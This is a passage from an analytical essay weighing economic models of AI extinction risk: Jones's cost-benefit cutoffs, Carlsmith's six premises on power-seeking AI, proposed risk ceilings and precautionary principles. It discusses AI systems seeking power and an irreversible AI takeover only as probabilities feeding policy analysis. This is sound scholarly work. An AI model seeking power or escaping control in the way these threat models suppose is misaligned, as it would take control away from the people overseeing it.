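In Jones's model, γ determines both how much people gain from becoming richer and how quickly the value they place on their own lives rises with income. Lashkari sets out the second relationship:

income elasticity of the VSL = γ + 1/v

The elasticity is the percentage by which the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises when income rises by 1%. With γ = 2 and v = 6 it is about 2.2, so a person who is 10% richer should value their life about 23% more. Lashkari gives an empirical range of 0.5 to 1, which implies that the richer person would value their life only 5% to 10% more and that γ is about 0.3 to 0.8. At those values of γ, utility has no ceiling, and Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

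Other evidence is less extreme. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, whose work Lashkari cites, estimated an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 from American data for 1940 to 1980. This implies a γ of about 1.3 to 1.5 and a cutoff for infinite consumption of roughly 16% to 25%, well above the 7.1% at γ = 2.

These studies compare ordinary incomes and small risks, so they cannot show what infinite wealth would be worth. But they show that Jones cannot take the VSL from labour markets, set γ at 2, and also claim to match the evidence on how the VSL changes with income. Someone who wrote only that life is precious and that wealth brings diminishing returns could hold both opinions without noticing a conflict.

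Formal models can also hide mistakes, like the one in Houlden's code for calculating pauses. Someone has to check the mathematics as carefully as the assumptions, and few readers of a blog post will do that.

### Finding which inputs matter

Models make it easy to change one input at a time and compare the results. This table does so for Jones's singularity case.

| Single change to the singularity case | Risk cutoff |
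|---|---|
| Future years discounted at 1% instead of 2% | 4.8% |
| No change (γ = 2) | 7.1% |
| Ordinary growth of 1% a year instead of 2% | 9.5% |
| γ of 1.5 instead of 2 | 16.7% |
| AI also halves the death rate | 30% |

To improve the estimate, a researcher would do better to study how AI might affect medicine than to refine forecasts of ordinary growth. Few people would guess the size of that difference from an essay about AI's benefits. However, the exercise can rank only the inputs in the model, so rivals, learning and tyranny would have seemed not to matter before anyone added them.

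### What have the models discovered?

One possible discovery from these models is that infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little. Jones told Stanford's business school in 2024 that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity". This is nearly true at γ = 2, where the risk cutoffs are 4.9% for 10% growth and 7.1% for a singularity, but badly wrong close to log utility, where they are 35% and 93.4%.

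The finding follows almost directly from choosing a utility function with a ceiling. Anyone who thinks a fourth television adds little to life can infer that a millionth adds less. Jones mainly showed that utility functions economists routinely use for other purposes imply that a singularity would have only modest value. That was worth pointing out to economists, but it is not evidence about how people would value the wealth a singularity would bring.

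The second candidate is that longer lives change the answer more than greater wealth does. Jones said in the same business school article that this surprised him. At γ = 2, replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption raises the cutoff by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24. Bostrom had already found the direction of this effect without a formal model. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that someone who cares only about people alive today has a reason to want rapid technological progress, because those people might live long enough to benefit from greatly extended lives. Jones added the size of the effect, which depends on capping the value of consumption while counting every extra year of life in full. Readers might well question that difference in treatment.

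A better candidate is the effect of making the planner care more about the future. If lifespans stay the same, lowering the planner's discount rate reduces the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. Many people would expect this, since a planner who values future generations has more to lose. But if AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, a result Jones calls "the surprise".

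Jones found the result by calculating, but he could then explain it without the main model, using his example of a population that doubles because everyone lives twice as long. Plain reasoning could therefore have reached it too. The result also disappears if people have fewer children as they live longer. Even so, a simple model was enough to refute the claim that concern for future generations always favours caution about AI.

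An article from the American Economic Association offers another example. It explains that cost-benefit analyses usually assess one threat at a time, when governments should consider them all together. Suppose five threats each carry a 1.5% chance of extinction, and removing any one of them permanently costs 7% of remaining consumption. With Jones's utility curve at γ = 2, removing each threat passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But the best plan is to remove only three, and removing all five leaves expected welfare no higher than removing none.

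Buying all five good programmes could cancel the entire benefit, even though each is worth its price. Anyone who has managed a household budget knows that they can't buy everything worth its price, but they probably wouldn't guess this result. It also matters for Jones's recommendation to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety, because he calculates that figure as though AI were the only threat to humanity that needed money.

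### When objections become models

The best evidence for formal modelling is how quickly critics' objections became new models. Lashkari organised his criticisms around the parts of Jones's formula: what a catastrophe is, how likely it is, what the planner can choose and what the planner tries to maximise. He then wrote two of his objections as equations, one in which the planner prepares for the worst of several plausible probabilities and one in which society decides again each period as it learns more.

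Other people have done the same with races, gradual adoption and extinction that comes long after an AI takeover. Some of these extensions showed that an objection can support the opposite of what it seems to, which critics would have had little chance of discovering without writing the objection down formally. Gans showed that society's ability to learn can favour using AI sooner if people learn from using it, even though the objection sounds like an argument for waiting. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, limiting companies' computing power can sometimes make disaster more likely, although the objection that companies are racing sounds like a reason to impose such limits.

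Modellers can also respond to criticism by choosing a better question, such as Shulman and Thornley's question of how much protection to buy.

### More models, more choices

A sceptic can reply that these extensions only give people more assumptions to choose from. At γ = 2, a small chance of permanent tyranny can reduce Jones's singularity cutoff to zero, while longer lives and a lower discount rate can raise it above 90%. Each change is defensible, and if no data can show which version is right, people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up can both find a respectable model to support their view.

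The models also contradict one another. For example, Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's differ on whether a larger catastrophe would restrain a race. In most of economics, researchers can eventually compare rival models with what happened, but here the only observation that would settle the matter is extinction, and nobody would survive to make the comparison.

Rodrik's account suggests a partial answer, which is to test a model's assumptions when researchers cannot test its outcome. Comparing the two race models shows which assumption to test, because they differ largely over whether firms can observe and respond to each other's progress. Researchers could investigate that by looking at how long AI companies keep new systems secret and how their rivals react to delays. This approach works much less well for the annual hazard, because nobody knows what to observe.

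Extensions also tend to cover what economists already know how to model. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes this complaint about a paper on AI and growth by Jones and Christopher Tonetti. He says there is nothing particularly "AI" about it, because a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago. That paper suggests AI will raise output by about 4% by 2040. *The A.I. Dilemma* assumes growth of 10% a year, which would multiply consumption about fourfold over the same period. Both assumptions belong in Rodrik's collection of models, but a government cannot learn from the collection which one describes the next 14 years.

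Familiar methods also influence which problems receive attention. The introduction to Jones's lecture at Markus' Academy raised resilience, including the possibility that society's response to a shock could make it worse. Neither of the models Jones then presented includes society's response. Growth, death rates and discounting are easy to put into equations, but political freedom and a government's competence in an emergency are harder, and economists have done much less with them. A problem left out of a model may look unimportant simply because nobody can test how much it affects the results.

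### Other ways to discipline an argument

Writing a story can also be demanding, which Cowen's challenge overlooks when it assumes that people who do not write models are just telling stories. In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe month by month how a race between AI companies and governments might end. They had to decide what each side knows, wants and does next, whereas an economist can write "1% a year" without making any of those decisions.

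Scenarios can mislead because added details make them more convincing but less probable. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people rated a California earthquake that caused a deadly flood as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The first event cannot be more likely, because the second includes it. Even a very simple probability model would have revealed the mistake.

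Forecasters can be proven wrong in public, a check that scenarios and cost-benefit models lack. Their errors about AI progress are now on record, though they learn little from these about extinction. No comparable test has shown anyone's choice of γ in a cost-benefit model to be wrong.

Philosophical arguments can be almost as explicit as equations. Joe Carlsmith's paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the danger into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming that the ones before it are true:

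| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
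| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gives his premises puts the risk at about 5%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* later turned the argument into software that lets readers change the assumptions. But most of the rigor came from separating the premises, which Carlsmith did in prose. A reader who expects safe systems to be easy to build can reject the third premise without doing any arithmetic.

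Verbal arguments still need scrutiny, and they do not always get it. In Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher who supports work on AI safety, says the classic arguments received too little scrutiny, given that they had influenced millions of dollars of spending and many careers. This gives some support to Cowen's impatience, although careful philosophical criticism could have addressed the problem as well as a model.

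Carlsmith's premises and Jones's equations are more useful together than separately. Carlsmith's 5% falls between Jones's cutoffs of 4.9% for 10% growth and 7.1% for a singularity, so it appears to support adopting AI only if the benefits are enormous. But Carlsmith's figure, like the tournament forecasts, includes the chance that nobody builds such systems. Because he lists his premises separately, readers can correct for this by assuming the first two are true, which raises the risk to about 10%, above both cutoffs. The comparison is still imperfect because Carlsmith counts permanent loss of power as well as extinction.

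## What could be used in place of a cost-benefit calculation?

Critics who reject cost-benefit models still have to say how governments should make decisions about AI. Governments could set a limit on risk and hold companies to it, or choose a safety goal and find the cheapest way to reach it. They could also follow the precautionary principle, under which they need not wait for scientific proof before acting to prevent serious harm. None of these approaches converts a catastrophe into an amount of consumption, but each requires some of the judgments that critics object to in Jones's models.

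### Limits on risk

Regulators already set risk limits for other dangerous technologies. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant.

A limit like this usually doesn't replace weighing costs and benefits, because someone weighed them to set it. CFG, a European think tank, compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. It found that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable by weighing a technology's benefits against the harm it might do. Companies then only have to show that their products are safe enough.

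The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that each AI company be required to incur less than 1% existential risk a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates.

The group derives the 1% from figures it offers only as an example. As in Gan's model of three racing labs, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk, but in this example the risk is of an irreversible AI takeover. With a limit, the United States could reduce that risk to about 40% and stay ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk would be about 42%. If the limit stretched development to 30 months and each company still used its full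 allowance, the combined risk would be 60%.

The proposed limit therefore reflects what the group thinks the United States could achieve alone, rather than what people would find tolerable. The group calls it "enormously high" and compares it with the Federal Aviation Administration's limit for aircraft, a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A limit of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour. At γ = 2, Jones's planner would reject a 40% risk of extinction even if AI brought infinite wealth and halved the death rate. The limit and Jones's result aren't directly comparable, since a takeover might not kill everyone and the planner can stop AI altogether. But they show that replacing a cost-benefit test with a limit does not necessarily make policy more cautious.

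Assessors would not need the curvature of utility, a discount rate or the value of a statistical life to apply the limit. Companies could also meet it by making AI safer instead of slowing down. The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer. This flexibility is an improvement on Jones's first model, where the only way to reduce the danger is to use less AI. The government could tighten or relax the limit as evidence came in.

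The limit does not solve the problem of measuring the probability of extinction, and may make it harder. Assessors would have to distinguish a 1% monthly risk from a 2% one while the technology was changing quickly. The AI Futures Project accepts that the assessors' estimates would be subjective, that companies would press assessors for favourable ones, and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. It also notes that METR, which already assesses AI companies' risks, does not put a number on them.

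A limit on each company's risk can also hide the total risk. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, points out that society accepts the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion of risk management is about one company at a time. If a fourth company joined three others at 1% a month each, the yearly risk would rise from 30% to 38% without any company exceeding its limit.

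In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Involving more people would make a threshold more legitimate, but they would still have to decide how much risk AI's benefits justify. AIGI wants regulators to consider those benefits alongside the risks, but concedes that the benefits are difficult to estimate.

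### Can a government limit both risk and delay?

A limit on risk may slow development so much that a rival country catches up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines whether a government can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay. His model divides AI developers' computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The monthly hazard is

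hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of running the current model, k is the danger of each step to a more capable one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Gan takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project's example. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from running the final model would be 2.82 a month, leaving only a 6% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for a month. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard 57-fold, or almost six halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.

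Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the government can delay it by up to 12 months before a rival catches up. That leaves 30 months in total, which is enough for the safety work if research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it were half as productive, the work would take at least 34.4 months, and no policy could both finish it and stay ahead of the rival. The same is true whenever productivity is below 57% of the assumed level.

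One policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 69% of that level. Developers spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow their original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the schedule takes up only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario.

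Customers would receive no AI services for 30 months, but they would lose only 13% of the services' value over five years, because services in the later years are worth far more than those in the first two.

Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and never converts one into the other. The table shows the results if safety research is as productive as he assumes.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of AI services over five years |
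|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None |
| 7.5 months of safety research first (cheapest way for this kind of policy to keep both promises) | 8% | 4.1% |
| A year of safety research first, with all spare computing power going to safety afterwards | 2% | 13% |

Most people could choose between these policies without putting a price on human life. Giving up another 9% of AI services over five years is a small sacrifice if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points. The choice is harder if development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, because the safest policy then means giving up 43% of AI services over five years. Deciding whether that is too much requires the comparison that Gan leaves out.

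### How much of this is judgment?

The 75% risk and the productivity of safety research are inputs to Gan's equations. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's example. Gan derives the productivity from the same group's 40%, by assuming that a year-long pause spent on safety research at the usual rate would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. This implies that a month of such research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, but nobody has measured the real figure.

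Gan also ran the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25%, 10% or 5%. The required productivity did not change, because he lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk. If a government kept the original ceiling and the full-speed risk were 10%, the hazard would have to fall only about fourfold, which would take a little over six months. The 57-fold reduction therefore depends on both how dangerous AI is assumed to be and how strict a ceiling is chosen.

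A monthly ceiling also guarantees little about the total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than the 75% at full speed. A ceiling can even increase the risk. Suppose safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, but the full-speed risk is still 75%. If developers slowed down just enough to stay under the ceiling, they would finish development 25 months late and the chance of catastrophe would be 82%, because they would spend longer running dangerous models. A limit on the total risk would give a stronger guarantee, but developers might not be able to meet it before the deadline.

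The government could instead limit something easier to observe. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. Auditors could check both requirements without estimating the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, rules of this kind delay AI by a year regardless of how well safety research goes. If the research achieved nothing, the rules would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points. The government would know the length of the delay without knowing whether it had made AI safer.

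### Choosing the goal before counting the cost

Another approach is cost-effectiveness analysis, in which a legislature or government chooses a goal and economists find the cheapest way to reach it. Governments have done this with climate change. In 2009, for example, the UK government stopped basing its carbon values on estimates of climate damage and began basing them on the cost of meeting its own emissions targets.

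This approach has some support in international law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* bases part of its case for regulating AI on the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under the declaration, states are not to use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. A measure is cost-effective if no cheaper one would provide the same protection. To pass a cost-benefit test, it would also have to be worth more than it costs, and Jones needs to value lives to make that comparison. The paper treats the proper role of cost-benefit analysis as a separate question.

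Jones's spending model can be used in this way. With his baseline values, including a ten-year risk of 1%, it gives a price for each goal:

| Goal for the ten-year risk | Spending needed each year for ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 3.2% of GDP |
| 0.75% | 10% of GDP |
| 0.6% | 23% of GDP |
| 0.5% | No amount is enough |

These figures do not depend on γ or the value of a statistical life, and they fit the if-then form that Robbins recommended. Voters can also hold a legislature responsible for its goal, but few could find the moral judgments in Jones's equations.

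But the figures depend just as much on how effectively spending reduces risk. If spending a year's GDP removed a quarter of the removable risk instead of half, lowering the total risk to 0.9% would cost 7.8% of GDP a year.

A cost-effectiveness calculation also can't show whether a goal is worth pursuing. In Jones's model, cutting the risk by a tenth costs 3.2% of GDP a year whether the risk is 1% or one in a million, so a government with that goal could spend that much on a negligible risk. It could avoid this by setting a target level of risk instead, but it would then need to estimate the current level.

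The method is more useful for deciding what to research. Gan fixes the ceiling and the deadline and then minimises lost services, so the policy with the smallest loss in his results table is the answer to a cost-effectiveness problem. If a regulator can rule out only productivity below 69% of the assumed level, meeting both the ceiling and the deadline sacrifices 13% of five-year services. If better evidence ruled out anything below the assumed level, the loss would fall to 4.1%. That reduction is a good reason to fund studies of how well safety research works, whatever value anyone places on human survival.

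### The precautionary principle

The Rio Declaration's wording is also the best-known version of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes it as an example of an official demand for precaution, and adds that states are to apply the principle "according to their capabilities".

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the precautionary principle now applies beyond the environment, including to AI. It quotes a representative of small island states, who said of climate change in 1991 that they could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us". The argument is even stronger for extinction, because nobody would be left to act on the proof.

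Lawyers disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. The weakest reading permits governments to regulate an uncertain danger, a stronger one obliges them to, and the most demanding requires developers to prove that a product is safe before they sell it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* calls this last version logical for AI, because developers should understand the dangers of their own systems before releasing them, but acknowledges that it lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

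The Future of Life Institute's proposal combines this burden with a limit on risk. Companies that wanted to release certain powerful systems would have to give national authorities an assessment showing that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle can rule out every option. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, which describes the principle as "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Building AI might lead to extinction, but banning it also carries risks, such as engineered pandemics and tyranny. If any serious possible harm is enough to prohibit a choice, the principle forbids governments from either building AI or banning it.

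The objection is strongest against versions of the principle that prohibit things. A version that only permits governments to regulate forbids nothing, but it also gives them little guidance on what to do.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to find a version between these extremes. His 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle* draws on John Rawls's account of when it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Gardiner would use the rule only when all of these conditions hold:

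- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they are considering are all realistic possibilities.

If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, that is a serious objection to cost-benefit models, but under the first condition it is also a reason to use maximin, which doesn't need an estimate. Someone still has to decide whether extinction is a realistic possibility. This is easier than deciding whether its probability is 1% or 2%, though a sceptic who regards AI takeover as science fiction would deny that extinction is a realistic possibility at all.

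Whether the second condition holds depends on what AI's benefits are worth, which is disputed. In Jones's model at γ = 2, infinite wealth adds less than 8% to total welfare, so a planner might care little about it. If AI also halved the death rate, the gain would be about 43%, and people who were old or ill would care a great deal. Under log utility, the possible gains have no limit. People who disagree about γ or the value of longer lives would therefore disagree about whether Gardiner's principle applies.

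Gardiner's conditions are a partial answer to Sunstein. Maximin favours refusing AI only if the worst realistic outcome of refusal is better than extinction. If an engineered pandemic could also kill everyone, refusal and adoption have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A planner could break the tie by choosing the option with the lower chance of extinction, but this would require the probabilities that maximin was meant to avoid.

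Other philosophers doubt that one principle can capture what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner that a few precautionary practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. Someone who accepts this might ask AI developers for several safeguards, such as tests before release and a reliable way to shut a system down, without deriving them all from one rule.

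Making the principle precise raises a further difficulty. *General Cautions about Precaution* (Stewart, 2021) describes an argument by the philosopher Martin Peterson that the precise versions he considers conflict with other standards of rational choice. For example, a rule that always prefers the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe would require giving up a cure for cancer to lower that chance from one in a billion to one in two billion. To avoid this, the rule would have to allow a large enough benefit to outweigh a small enough risk, and its users would again need to compare the two.

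The precautionary principle may help more with the problem that no single decision-maker controls AI. In a 2001 case about a British nuclear fuel plant, an international tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the plant's risks. A similar duty for AI would help rival countries see each other's progress, which Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests they must do to restrain each other. But *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* concedes that it remains unclear exactly what the principle requires, so a government that wanted to keep racing could claim that it was already being careful enough.
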